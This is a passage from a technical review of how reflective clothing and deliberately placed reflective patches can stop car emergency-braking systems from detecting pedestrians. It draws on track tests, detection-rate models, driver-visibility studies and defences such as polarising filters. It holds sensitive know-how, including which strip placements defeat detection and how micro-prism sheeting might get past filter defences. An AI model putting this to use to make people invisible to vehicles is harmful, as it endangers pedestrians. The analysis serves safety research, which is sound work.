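| Reflective strips, low beams | 0 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 0% | 0% | 82% |
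| | 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| White, low beams | 0 lux | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 95% | 33% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Black, high beams | 0 lux | 40% | 68% | 100% |

The Honda never slowed for the jacket or the strips. On an unlit road with low beams, it didn't slow for any outfit, so those runs can't show an effect of clothing. The effect appears only under road lighting, where the car slowed for black and white clothing but not for either reflective outfit.

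The Mazda never slowed for the mannequin wearing the strips either, but it did slow at every light level when the mannequin wore the jacket. The jacket has far more reflective material than the strips, so reflected light alone doesn't explain the difference. The arrangement of the strips or their position on the body must have affected whether this car slowed. Niu and colleagues similarly found that all-white clothing hid its wearer from their infrared camera much less often than a pattern of black and white tape.

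The Mazda's averages also suggest that the jacket helped on an unlit road, where the car's speed fell by 53%, compared with 30% for black clothing. This difference is less certain because it comes from very few runs. Kidd and Spivey allowed up to three runs per condition and stopped after two if the car had slowed by at least 37 km/h in both or by no more than 3 km/h in both. The Forester made 53 runs, two for each of the 26 conditions plus one more. Each value in the table combines both crossing directions, so it usually averages about four runs, and one extra full stop would raise it by 25 percentage points. The Honda's result for white clothing fell from 95% to 62% when the road lighting doubled, which is hard to explain except by chance.

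The zeros for the strips are more reliable because they come from about 12 runs for each of the two cars. But if the runs were independent, 12 failures in a row would still be compatible with a car that brakes up to about 22% of the time. Kidd and Spivey made no statistical comparisons because they had only three cars, which behaved very differently.

The Forester's one collision was probably worse than the press release suggests. According to IIHS, the car slowed by more than 80% even in that run. But if the car stopped fully in every other run, an 82% reduction in that one would put its overall average near 100%, higher than the 98% Kidd and Spivey report. The figures fit better if 82% is the average of five runs, four of them full stops. The car would then have slowed by only about 10% in the fifth. So the strips may occasionally make even the best of the three systems fail almost completely.

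### Darkness without reflective clothing

Many systems work poorly at night, as the Honda did when it failed to brake for plain black clothing on an unlit road. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that when IIHS introduced a night-time rating in 2022, only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top grade, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit. The Forester later earned the top grade, "superior", and the CR-V earned the second-highest, "advanced". IIHS had not rated the CX-5.

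A larger series gives a better idea of typical performance. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, started with 6,919 of the institute's tests and analysed 5,894 of them, from 212 vehicles of model years 2018 to 2023. They calculated a "brake threat number", which is usually the deceleration a car needs to avoid a collision divided by the greatest deceleration it can achieve:

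BTN = v² / (2 · d · a_max),

where v is the closing speed, d is the distance to the pedestrian and a_max is the greatest possible deceleration. A car that starts braking 12 m away at 40 km/h needs about 5.1 m/s². If it can reach 9.8 m/s², its BTN is 0.52. Above 1, braking can no longer prevent the collision.

On average, the systems could brake in time at closing speeds below 67 km/h in daylight or with high beams at night, and below 49 km/h with low beams at night. The tests with reflective clothing took place at 40 km/h, so an average system should have been able to stop.

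That average overstates the systems' performance, though, because the analysis left out tests in which the car didn't brake automatically at all, which was the main failure with reflective clothing.

Kidd and Spivey cite a 2022 study by Cicchino, which found that pedestrian AEB reduced the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but found no benefit on unlit roads at night. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in the dark.

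Reflective clothing can't take away much protection if a system rarely prevents crashes on dark roads, but the harm grows as night-time braking improves. The American motoring association AAA measured such an improvement in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). In 2019, its four test cars did not avoid the mannequin in any of 16 night-time runs. Newer versions of the same four models avoided it in 12 of 20 runs.

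### Later tests with work clothing

Kidd and Spivey put their strips on black cloth, but safety clothing usually has strips on bright yellow or orange fabric. They suggested that the bright fabric might keep the outline of the body intact. AAA tested a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that meet the highest American visibility class. The cars drove at 40 km/h on low beams without road lighting, and the mannequin crossed at 5 km/h. Each car made five runs per outfit.

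| Car | Plain clothing: braked | Plain clothing: avoided | Work clothing: braked | Work clothing: avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Across all four cars, the work clothing made almost no difference, with 12 collisions avoided in plain clothing and 13 in work clothing. But the Accord neither warned nor braked for the work clothing in any run, while it responded to plain clothing in three. With only five runs per outfit, this could be chance. If the clothing had no effect, all three responses would still fall among the plain-clothing runs one time in 12. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because the result matches that of the CR-V, another Honda.

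The Accord stopped in time for both outfits in every daytime run, so it could recognise a person in this clothing. It failed only in the dark, when headlamps made the strips shine.

In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC published a test of six current cars: a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. For each car and scenario, ADAC first found the highest speed at which the car could avoid a mannequin without reflective clothing in the dark, then repeated the test at that speed with reflective clothing. Darkness alone therefore can't explain the failures, though it can explain some of the Honda's.

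All six cars stopped for an adult in an ordinary safety vest. Nearly all either failed to detect an adult in standard reflective work clothing or detected the adult far too late. All six detected a child in dark clothing, but nearly every car failed to detect the child when the child wore reflective clothing and a school bag.

These tests are the strongest evidence that ordinary reflective clothing can stop a working system from braking, but their design also makes failures easy to cause. A car travelling at the highest speed from which it can stop in time will hit the pedestrian if it brakes even slightly late. The published results don't include the number of runs or the speed of each car. The school bag also changes the child's outline, so reflection may not be the only cause of the failures with the child.

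The CLA was the only car to detect a child in reflective clothing who ran out from behind a parked car. It still had difficulty with the work clothing, according to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*, an Austrian news report. It warned too late or braked only partly, so it did not always prevent the collision.

Honda responded to the first of these studies in a statement in Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025). The company promised to analyse the results closely to improve future models, but called the tests "non-standard". Mazda and Subaru don't appear to have published a response. The Accord's later failure doesn't show whether Honda acted on its promise, because AAA tested a 2024 model.

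### Why some cars fail to brake

Kidd and Spivey suspect that the cars detected the strips as separate pieces rather than a whole body. They cite Transport Canada research by Charlebois and colleagues (2023) to support the idea that clothing may not help a camera-based system if it distorts the human form the system is designed to detect. This would explain why the Mazda braked for a jacket that lit up the whole torso but not for scattered strips. It could also explain the Honda's failure with the jacket, since a bright torso above dark legs is also an incomplete human shape.

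ADAC's experts suspect that reflective strips near the ground confuse the braking systems. In *Stichprobe* (2026), a spokesman told the news agency dpa-AFX that such strips are found on work trousers and on the clothing of a child riding a bicycle. An ordinary vest has reflective material only on the torso, and all six cars braked for it. The Mazda's results also fit this pattern. Low beams light the legs much more strongly than the chest, so strips on the legs should also be the brightest. But the Camry, Malibu and Model 3 all braked for reflective work trousers, so low strips don't confuse every system.

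No one has tested these two ideas separately. Researchers could do so by putting the same strips only on the arms, only on the legs, and in arbitrary positions on both. The last version would also show whether strips are especially harmful at the joints, which an attacker would want to know.

Poor detection in the dark can explain the Honda's results on the unlit road, but not those at 20 lux, where it slowed for black and white clothing. It also can't explain the Mazda's results, because that car slowed for all the other outfits at every light level.

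Exposure is also an unlikely explanation for the Mazda. If the reflective material made the camera darken its image, the jacket should have caused more trouble than the narrow strips. Limited dynamic range does not explain the result well either. With the material and headlamps assumed in the optics section, 20 lux of road lighting would cut the contrast between a patch on the chest and dark cloth at 30 m from 2,700 to 1 to about 44 to 1, which even a simple sensor can record in one exposure. Yet neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the strips under that lighting. This argument is weaker for the legs, where the headlamp light is stronger and the strips would remain much brighter than the cloth.

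The systems may also be tuned too closely to standard test mannequins, which wear black shirts and blue trousers in the institute's usual test. Kidd and Spivey warn that strict requirements for a mannequin's appearance may encourage software that works on the test track but performs poorly with other clothing. At 20 lux, the Mazda reduced its speed by 84% for black clothing but only 32% for white, although white clothing is easier to see and isn't retroreflective. Tuning may explain some of the differences between outfits but not all of them, because the Honda did better with white than with black and ADAC's cars all braked for the safety vest.

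Radar should help, because its radio waves don't depend on visible light. Kidd and Spivey say that two of the three cars had radar as well as a camera, but they don't say which two. CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems* identifies the Forester's system as Subaru's EyeSight, and ADAC's press release *Pkw-Notbremsassistenten* describes the braking system in a Subaru as a stereo camera. The Honda and the Mazda were therefore probably the two with radar, and the Forester, which did best, probably relied on cameras alone.

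The radar most likely picked up the mannequin, since test mannequins are designed to resemble people to various sensors. But radar also picks up posts, parked cars and metal covers in the road. To avoid braking for these, a system may require the camera to confirm that an object is a person. Such a system won't brake for a person the camera fails to recognise, even if the radar detects them.

A stereo camera can measure distance without recognising the object. It compares two images taken side by side:

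Z = f · B / s,

where Z is the distance to a point, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and s is how far the point shifts between the two images. With a focal length of 2,400 pixels and cameras 35 cm apart, a strip 20 m away shifts by 42 pixels and a wall 60 m away by 14. The strip therefore stands out clearly from the background, and its sharp edges make it easy to match between the images. The Forester could have used this to detect an obstacle even when it didn't recognise a person, but Kidd and Spivey had no access to the software and couldn't check.

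ADAC's results also suggest that the type of sensor isn't decisive. The six cars included both camera-only systems and systems that combine a camera with radar, according to *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* on the Czech motoring site Auto.cz. ADAC puts more blame on the software that classifies road users than on the hardware, and expects updates to fix many of the failures. The CLA's success with the child is consistent with that explanation, but ADAC didn't establish the cause for each car.

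### From missed frames to failed braking

The track tests measure collisions, whereas Chen and colleagues measured missed detections in altered photographs. On night-time frames, their attack had success rates of 36.7% against YOLOv3 and 83.2% against RetinaNet, both trained only on COCO. A car with one of these detectors would fail to brake at a different rate, because it decides over many frames.

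Suppose a car brakes only after finding the pedestrian in at least three of five consecutive frames. If the detector misses a share m of frames and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of confirming the pedestrian in one such window is

P = Σ (from k = 3 to 5) C(5, k) · (1 − m)^k · m^(5−k),

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of five. With m = 36.7%, P is 74%. With m = 83.2%, it is only 4%. The requirement for several detections therefore makes a weak attack less harmful and a strong one more harmful, at least within a single window.

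A car has many five-frame windows in which to confirm a pedestrian. In AAA's test, the mannequin started walking about 3.6 seconds before it would have been hit. The Accord avoided it when it began braking 0.8 or 0.9 seconds before the expected collision, so the system had well over two seconds to detect the mannequin. At 20 frames a second, two seconds contain 40 frames and 36 overlapping windows. If misses are independent, a detector that misses 36.7% of frames would almost certainly confirm the pedestrian at some point in those two seconds, and one that misses 83.2% would confirm the pedestrian about 45% of the time.

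In practice, misses cluster across frames. If a miss in the first frame means a miss in every frame, a longer approach does not help the car detect the pedestrian, and the car fails to confirm the pedestrian in 36.7% or 83.2% of approaches. The table compares these extremes with a case in which each result lasts half a second and the next is independent of it.

| Assumption | Never confirmed, 36.7% of frames missed | Never confirmed, 83.2% of frames missed |
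|---|---|---|
| One window of five independent frames | 26% | 96% |
| Two seconds, all frames independent | less than 0.01% | 55% |
| Two seconds, same result for each half-second | 2% | 48% |
| Two seconds, same result throughout | 37% | 83% |

Correlation between frames usually helps the attacker. At the higher miss rate, however, half-second runs of identical results make confirmation slightly more likely than independent frames do, because a single half-second run of detections meets the three-in-five requirement and a few isolated detections don't.

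The same success rate per image can therefore mean that the car fails to confirm the pedestrian in almost no approaches or in more than a third of them. To narrow this range, researchers would need to record every frame of an approach, along with the distance to the pedestrian. All of these figures also depend on the rule for confirming a pedestrian, which carmakers generally don't publish.

The track results suggest that some real failures last for the whole approach. The Honda and the Mazda each failed to detect the mannequin wearing reflective strips in about 12 runs. Even if a car missed 83.2% of frames, it would fail 12 approaches in a row less than once in a thousand attempts if the misses were independent. Such a streak would be plausible only with a miss rate close to 90%. Either these cars missed the mannequin in nearly every frame, or their misses were strongly correlated.

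The timing of braking also affects the outcome. The Accord responded to the mannequin in plain clothing three times at night, and AAA recorded braking at distances of 9.9, 8.9 and 5.9 m. The car stopped in time in the first two cases and hit the mannequin at 17.5 km/h in the third. Braking came about 0.24 seconds later in the third case than in the second, which is five frames at 20 frames a second. An attack that delays detection by that much can cause a collision even if the car eventually detects the pedestrian. Late braking still reduces the harm, because a car at 17.5 km/h has about a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 40 km/h.

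## Who notices the patches, by day and by night

In the track tests, a Honda and a Mazda never slowed for a mannequin with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Designers of safety clothing use that arrangement because it helps drivers recognise a person at night, which counts against the claim that a reflective attack is stealthy.

Chen and colleagues make that claim. They object to earlier attacks because drivers, road guards or other observers could notice them and step in before any harm is done. Stealth could mean several things here:

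- Nobody notices the patches by day.
- People see the patches shine at night but think nothing of it.
- The driver doesn't see the pedestrian.
- Someone who inspects the clothing later finds nothing suspicious.

Chen and colleagues show example pictures comparing their patches with other attacks in normal light, in low light and under headlights, but they didn't ask any observers what they noticed. Tsuruoka and colleagues asked people how natural their patches looked by day and by night, but those patches were on traffic signs. Road safety researchers have measured how far away drivers recognise pedestrians in ordinary reflective clothing. Nobody appears to have tested whether adversarial patches would go unnoticed in a later inspection.

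### Matching the clothing by day

The daytime claim rests on patches that are transparent or have the colour of the garment. Tsuruoka and colleagues measured how closely four red reflective materials match the red of a stop sign. From the RGB values, they calculated the distance between two colours as

√(ΔR² + ΔG² + ΔB²),

where ΔR, ΔG and ΔB are the differences in red, green and blue. At 600 lux, the four materials were between 12 and 38 away from the sign's red. For comparison, they give a value of 90 for the stickers in an earlier attack. Under a headlamp, the colours of the same four materials shifted by 252 to 360.

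A patch's colour is easier to match to a road sign than to a jacket, because manufacturers make reflective sheeting in the few standard colours that signs use, whereas clothes come in any shade. Chen and colleagues chose a 3M sheeting from a range made for road signs. Even in the right colour, smooth plastic may reflect light differently from cloth. Thirteen patches of the size they simulated would also cover much of the jacket. A driver might well overlook them by day, but the wearer probably wouldn't, and the most believable version of the threat depends on the wearer suspecting nothing.

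Niu and colleagues have a better case that passers-by won't notice their patches, because people can't see the near-infrared light that makes the tape shine at night. Tape of any colour works in that light, even black, so an attacker can match it to their clothing. But they also support their claim only with example photographs, and anyone watching the camera's picture, such as a guard, would see a figure in bold blocks of black and white.

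Headlamps emit visible light, so this advantage doesn't carry over to the road. If a patch shines brightly enough to disturb a car's camera, people close to the headlamps can see it shine too.

### How natural the altered signs looked

Tsuruoka and colleagues recruited 50 people online and kept 37 valid responses after an attention check. Each participant rated 60 images on a computer screen. The images showed five versions of a sign by day and by night, from a driver's and a pedestrian's position, at 10, 15 and 20 m. Participants rated whether the sign appeared natural on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), so lower scores mean the sign looked more natural.

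The five versions were a plain sign, two signs with reflective patches and two copies of earlier sticker attacks. One reflective sign targeted a detector and the other a classifier. The day and night rows in the table are averages of the published scores.

| Images | Plain sign | Reflective patch (detector) | Reflective patch (classifier) | Earlier stickers, first attack | Earlier stickers, second attack |
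|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.81 | 1.94 | 2.04 | 3.69 | 4.19 |
| Day | 1.85 | 1.87 | 1.94 | 3.96 | 4.11 |
| Night | 1.77 | 2.01 | 2.14 | 3.43 | 4.26 |
| Night, driver's view, 20 m | 1.76 | 2.21 | 2.82 | 1.94 | 3.97 |

By day, the signs with reflective patches looked almost as natural as the plain one. At night, the gap in naturalness widened to between 0.2 and 0.4 points, which is still small compared with the gap for the earlier stickers.

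The last row is the exception, because both reflective signs looked less natural than one of the sticker attacks when seen from the driver's position at 20 m by night. Tsuruoka and colleagues explain that those stickers had become nearly invisible at that distance, while the reflective patches still shone. From the same position, the score for the classifier patch rose from 1.94 at 10 m to 2.18 at 15 m and 2.82 at 20 m, while the plain sign's score hardly changed. The patch was therefore beginning to look odd at the longest distance tested, and drivers usually first see a sign from much farther away. Each score comes from a single image, though, so the trend could be due to the particular pictures used.

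Tsuruoka and colleagues write in one place that they shuffled the images for each participant and in another that everyone saw them in the same order. If the order was fixed, a reflective patch might have looked more natural just because it followed a garish sticker. The published averages also fit 34 participants rather than 37, since 37 whole-number ratings can't average 1.82.

The participants were asked to judge whether a sign looked natural, which is different from noticing it unprompted. An average can also hide a suspicious minority, and on a real road only one of them needs to report the sign. For example, if nine in ten people gave a sign an average of 1.71 and the tenth gave it a 5, the overall score would be 2.04.

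### Scores for image similarity

Tsuruoka and colleagues also compared pictures of the altered stop signs with a picture of the plain one, using two scores on which 1 means identical. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. Its usual form is

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)],

where μ_x and μ_y are the average brightness of the two windows, σ_x² and σ_y² are their variances (a measure of contrast), and σ_xy measures how well their light and dark areas coincide. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero.

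The other score, LPIPS, compares a neural network's internal responses to both images, which should reflect the content of the pictures better than a comparison of brightness. LPIPS normally measures difference, but Tsuruoka and colleagues reversed it so that a higher value means greater similarity.

The reflective patches scored 0.60 and 0.59 on SSIM, against 0.47 and 0.50 for the earlier stickers. On LPIPS, both reflective versions scored 0.91 and both sticker attacks scored 0.76. So the reflective signs were closer to the plain sign, though an SSIM of 0.6 is far from identical.

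Tsuruoka and colleagues don't state whether these pictures show the signs by day or under headlights, and the difference could be large. For example, if a window of plain dark cloth has a brightness of 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, a well-matched patch with a brightness of 25 gives an SSIM of 0.98. The same patch at 255 under headlights gives 0.16.

Neither the scores nor the user study covers a person in patched clothing. Both scores need a picture of the same scene without the patches, and a walking person's pose would differ between the two pictures, which alone would lower the score. A low score also wouldn't mean that the clothing looked suspicious, because a jacket with ordinary reflective trim looks very different from a plain one at night and nobody finds it strange.

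The ratings don't transfer easily because everyone knows what a stop sign should look like, while a jacket can have squares on it by design. People might accept odd patches on a jacket more readily than on a sign. But they also see clothes from closer up and for much longer than they see a passing sign.

### How far away drivers recognise a pedestrian

The best evidence on the stealth claim concerns whether the driver sees the pedestrian, and most of it counts against the attacker. In *Making night-time pedestrians safer using innovative clothing designs* (Black, Brough and colleagues, 2023), 14 young drivers drove round a closed circuit at night on low beams, without street lighting. Two experimenters walked on the spot at the roadside, facing the car or sideways to it. The drivers tapped a pad as soon as they recognised a pedestrian. On 4 of the 14 laps, one of the experimenters was missing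 or stood somewhere else, so that the drivers couldn't simply respond at the usual places.

The table gives the average distance at which drivers recognised each outfit, and the area of reflective material they could see.

| Outfit | Reflective area, facing / sideways | Recognised, facing | Recognised, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black with 1.5 cm strips on the joints | 78 / 78 cm² | 143 m | 149 m |
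| Black with patterned 1.5 cm strips on the joints | 39 / 39 cm² | 124 m | 131 m |
| Black with 0.75 cm strips on the joints | 39 / 39 cm² | 134 m | 137 m |
| Sports clothing with some reflective parts | 45 / 29 cm² | 83 m | 66 m |
| Fluorescent yellow top, black trousers | none | 54 m | 54 m |
| Black | none | 32 m | 36 m |

Black and colleagues cite a stopping distance of about 45 m from 60 km/h on a dry road. On average, drivers recognised the pedestrian in black too late to stop, and recognised the one in the fluorescent top with less than 10 m to spare. They recognised the pedestrian in sports clothing from farther away, but the distances varied widely. If the distances followed a normal distribution, drivers would recognise the sideways pedestrian too late more than a quarter of the time.

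The position of the strips mattered more than their area. Seen from the front, the thinnest strips had slightly less reflective material than the sports clothing, yet drivers recognised pedestrians wearing them 50 m earlier. Strips on the wrists, elbows, knees and ankles trace the swing of the limbs, and people recognise that movement as walking even when they can't see the body. This may partly explain why the same arrangement helps drivers but fails with some cars. A detector that examines one image at a time, like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment, can't use movement.

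Adversarial patches wouldn't necessarily fall on the joints, so a reflective vest is a closer comparison. *Night-time pedestrian conspicuity* (2017) describes a similar experiment that recorded the eye movements of 14 young drivers. The pedestrians wore black clothing and a standard reflective vest, either alone or with extra markings on the joints. Drivers recognised the pedestrians at 185 m with the vest alone and at 319 m with the markings. They first looked at the pedestrian after 3.5 seconds with the vest alone and after 1.1 seconds with the markings. They then needed to look for 6.1 seconds before responding to the vest alone, compared with 3.4 seconds with the markings.

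So drivers take longer to work out what a bright torso is, but they still recognise it long before they have to brake. The two experiments used different amounts of material, so their distances shouldn't be compared directly. Thirteen patches of Chen and colleagues' simulated size would have about 80 times the visible area of the thinnest strips in Black and colleagues' experiment, and a driver watching the road would be very unlikely to miss them.

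These drivers were young, and those in Black and colleagues' experiment all had normal vision. In *Limitations in Drivers' Ability to Recognize Pedestrians at Night*, Wood, Tyrrell and Carberry tested ten drivers aged 21 to 34 and ten aged 60 to 75, with and without glare. They found that age, clothing, headlamp beam and glare all affected how well drivers recognized pedestrians. An older driver facing oncoming headlights would probably need to get closer.

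### The driver's eye and the camera

The driver could still miss the glow if a patch returned light to the camera but not to the driver's eyes. Suppose a car's headlamps are 1.2 m apart, with the camera midway between them and 0.6 m higher. The driver's eyes are 0.45 m above the lamps and 0.35 m to one side of the middle. The table gives the observation angles.

| Distance | Driver's eyes, nearer lamp | Driver's eyes, farther lamp | Camera, either lamp |
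|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0.5° | 1.0° | 0.8° |
| 30 m | 1.0° | 2.0° | 1.6° |
| 15 m | 2.0° | 4.0° | 3.2° |

The driver's eyes are closer to one lamp than the camera is to either, so on the reference curve for road signs, the patch would look about 40% brighter to the driver than to the camera at any distance where the curve holds. A micro-prism material with an uneven beam could change that figure. But at 30 m or more, no common material returns a beam narrow enough to make the patch bright to the camera but dull to the driver.

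The driver's eyes also cope with the brightness better than a camera does. In the earlier example of a chest patch 30 m away, low beams gave the patch a luminance of about 14 candela per square metre, a fraction of a typical computer screen's. That may saturate a camera exposed for a dark road, but it wouldn't dazzle a driver.

The driver, who can prevent the collision, has one of the best views of the patch, while passers-by have a much poorer one. Someone standing 5 m to the side of the same car would see the patch at an angle of more than 9° from the lamps, well outside the main beam. Chen and colleagues may therefore be right that people on the pavement wouldn't notice anything at night.

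### When nobody is watching

A material that hides the wearer from the car's software will therefore tend to reveal the wearer to an attentive driver. How dangerous it is depends on how often the driver is watching. Suppose the software fails to brake in a share c of approaches, the driver isn't watching in a share q, and a driver who is watching still reacts too late in a share m. If these failures are independent, the share of approaches that end in a collision is

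c · [q + (1 − q) · m].

This example uses invented values. For black clothing, the software fails 50% of the time (c) and a watching driver reacts too late 50% of the time (m). For clothing with reflective strips, the software always fails (c = 100%), but a watching driver reacts too late only 5% of the time (m = 5%). If the driver always watches, 25% of approaches end in a collision when the pedestrian wears black clothing and 5% when the pedestrian wears the strips. If nobody watches, the figures are 50% and 100%. With these values, the strips lead to more collisions than black clothing once the driver is inattentive in more than about 29% of approaches.

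The drivers in Black and colleagues' experiment knew they were looking for pedestrians and had practised the task, so they probably recognised them from farther away than people driving home would. *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving*, a review of research on where drivers look, describes two experiments by Graf and Krebs with drivers who didn't expect anything at the roadside. These drivers detected objects, including a small carton and a model pedestrian, later by night than by day, and high beams helped only slightly or not at all. According to the same review, though, drivers generally detect conspicuous objects earlier, so an unprepared driver should still notice a shining patch somewhat earlier than dark clothing.

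A driver looking at a phone gets no such benefit, and a driverless car has nobody to notice the patches. Automatic braking is most valuable in these situations.

### Reflections that look ordinary

Tsuruoka and colleagues argue that people who see the patches shine have no reason to find them unnatural, because safety equipment and protective clothing make reflections common on roads at night. The argument is even stronger for clothing than for signs, since a driver who sees a shining jacket is unlikely to suspect an attack. Black and colleagues note that more and more sportswear includes reflective parts, and Kidd and Spivey point out that road workers and emergency staff wear features similar to the strips in their track tests.

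The wearer may not suspect a patch either. Black and colleagues cite research in which pedestrians overestimated their visibility at night. Someone who noticed their jacket shining in headlights would probably feel safer.

A driver who recognises a person in reflective clothing can avoid a collision without suspecting an attack. Familiar-looking reflections help the attacker only if the driver mistakes the patches for a road sign, a marker post or a parked car and doesn't slow down.

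Tyrrell, Wood and colleagues (2009), in *Seeing pedestrians at night*, tested whether extra points of light made it harder for 12 younger and 12 older drivers to see pedestrians on a closed road. They concluded, as the subtitle states, that visual clutter does not mask biological motion, but this applies to markings on the joints. Patches on the chest alone don't trace the movement of the limbs, so drivers could more easily confuse them with other reflectors, especially from far away. The slower responses to the plain vest also suggest this. A fair test would put a person in adversarial patches among real signs and marker posts and measure when drivers recognise the person.

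### Inspecting the jacket afterwards

An attacker who uses a projector can take it away, but reflective patches stay on the clothing. They may look dull to an investigator in daylight, but a phone photo taken with flash would probably reveal them. If the flash is 1.5 cm from the lens, the observation angle at 2 m is only about 0.4°, which is small enough for the lens to catch the returned light. The car may also have recorded video in which the patches shine.

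Finding reflective material would prove little about anyone's intentions, because so many clothes contain it. Large squares of road-sign sheeting in the colour of the jacket would be harder to explain than ordinary trim. To find out whether someone chose the positions to mislead a detector, an investigator could photograph the jacket under headlights, run several detectors on the pictures and repeat the test with the same patches in random positions. Ordinary work clothes would pass that inspection, because nobody arranged their strips for that purpose. Some cars fail to brake for people wearing such clothes too.

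## Countermeasures and how well they have been tested

On test tracks, some production cars have failed to brake for people in ordinary safety clothing. Deliberately placed patches have made production cars misread a speed-limit sign, but no published test has shown such patches keeping a car from braking for a pedestrian. A countermeasure that works only against deliberate patches would therefore miss the better-documented danger to pedestrians. Carmakers could change the software, the sensors or the light that reaches the camera, and regulators could change the tests that cars must pass.

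### Crossed filters on the headlamp and the camera

Light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel. The light from an ordinary lamp vibrates in all of these directions, and a polarising filter lets through only the part that vibrates along one axis. If this polarised light, with intensity I₀, then meets a second filter whose axis is turned by an angle θ, the intensity that gets through is

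I = I₀ · cos²θ,

which is all of it at 0° and none at 90°.

Tsuruoka and colleagues built DPR Shield, a defence for traffic signs, on this principle. One polarising filter covers the headlamp, and a second, turned 90° to the first, covers the camera. The researchers argue that a retroreflective patch returns the light with its polarisation intact, so the camera's filter blocks it. A matt surface scatters the light and scrambles its polarisation, so about half of that light passes the filter and the camera still records the sign.

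They tested DPR Shield with real material at 15 m, using attacks that had succeeded every time without it.

| Attack | Success rate without filters | Success rate with filters |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, detector | 100% | 0% |
| Stop sign, classifier | 100% | 0% |
| Speed-limit sign, detector | 100% | 0% |
| Speed-limit sign, classifier | 100% | 25% |

Both systems still recognised every unaltered sign. The stop-sign patches were made of micro-prism material and the speed-limit patches of glass-bead material. The glass-bead material turned dark behind the filters. Glass-bead patches also stopped working completely on stop signs, where a dark patch hardly shows against the red. A dark patch stands out on the white face of a speed-limit sign, which probably explains the remaining 25%.

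The researchers also tried a single filter on the camera, which dims patches and matt surfaces alike. It had no effect on the speed-limit attacks, but the success rate of one of the two stop-sign attacks fell from 100% to 4%, and that of the other to 89% (the text and the table differ on which was which). Since dimming alone nearly stopped one attack, it may also explain part of DPR Shield's success, rather than polarisation. Turning the camera's filter parallel to the headlamp's would settle this, because matt surfaces would look just as dim as before while the patches stayed bright.

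Micro-prisms are also a problem because they change the polarisation of the light they return considerably. Their faces have no metal coating, and each of the three total reflections inside the plastic delays light vibrating in one direction relative to light vibrating in the other. For an ideal prism with a refractive index of 1.55, lit head-on, about 38% of the returned light would pass a crossed filter, averaged over all orientations of the prism. Some industrial light barriers depend on this effect, using crossed filters that block the glint from a shiny package but let through the light from a prism reflector. Glass beads with metal behind them preserve polarisation much better, which fits the darkening that Tsuruoka and colleagues saw.

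The difference matters a lot on dark clothing. The table is based on the earlier estimate that a patch 30 m away is 2,700 times as bright as the cloth around it, and on the assumption that half of the light from the cloth passes through the camera's filter.

| Share of the patch's light that passes the crossed filter | Brightness relative to the cloth |
|---|---|
| No filters fitted | 2,700 to 1 |
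| 1% | 54 to 1 |
| 10% | 540 to 1 |
| 38% (ideal plastic prism) | 2,050 to 1 |

The filters could therefore reduce reflections from the glass-bead trim common on safety clothing, whether or not the trim is part of an attack. They might do very little against the micro-prism sheeting that Chen and colleagues chose for their attack.

The filters also reduce the light that reaches the camera. An ideal filter passes half of the headlamp's output, and the camera's filter passes half of what the clothing scatters back, which leaves a quarter. Light from street lamps passes through only the camera's filter, so half of it remains. Illuminance falls with the square of distance, so a dark jacket at 30 m would look as dim to the camera as it would at 60 m without the filters. Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest brighter headlamps. To restore the camera's image, the lamps would have to produce four times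 as much light, and twice the usual amount would leave the filter and shine towards oncoming drivers. With the existing lamps, the car's own driver would have half the usual headlamp light. The filters would also make pedestrians in plain dark clothing, who are already hard to detect at night, even harder to detect.

Nobody has published a test of DPR Shield on a pedestrian, and the sign tests used a stationary camera with no windscreen in front of it. Strained glass can change polarisation, so a windscreen might weaken the filters' effect. Real road signs are usually retroreflective over their whole face, and crossed filters could darken them too. Tsuruoka and colleagues didn't test the defence against an attacker who knows about the filters. They expect such an attacker might combine several reflective materials, or find an arrangement that works with very little reflected light.

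Street lighting reduces the contrast between the reflective patch and the cloth by brightening the cloth. Kidd and Spivey cite American guidance that recommends 20 lux at crosswalks, measured 1.5 m above the road, from lamps at least 3 m in front of the crossing so that they light the side of the pedestrian that drivers see. In the track tests, more lighting never clearly made braking worse, but the Honda and the Mazda did not respond to the test pedestrian in reflective strips even at 20 lux. Lighting helps against darkness, but it can't be relied on to solve the problem with reflective clothing. High beams would brighten the patch and the cloth by the same proportion, so the ratio between them would not change. Kidd and Spivey tested high beams only with black clothing.

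### Masking the image and looking for patches

Software can try to remove a patch's influence without changing the light. PatchCleanser, a defence for image classifiers, covers part of the picture with a blank mask, runs the classifier, then moves the mask and repeats. The mask positions overlap, so at least one hides the whole patch, provided the patch is no larger than the defence assumes. If every run gives the same label, PatchCleanser accepts it. If one label differs, PatchCleanser keeps the mask that produced it, adds a second mask in each position in turn, and accepts that label only if it never changes.

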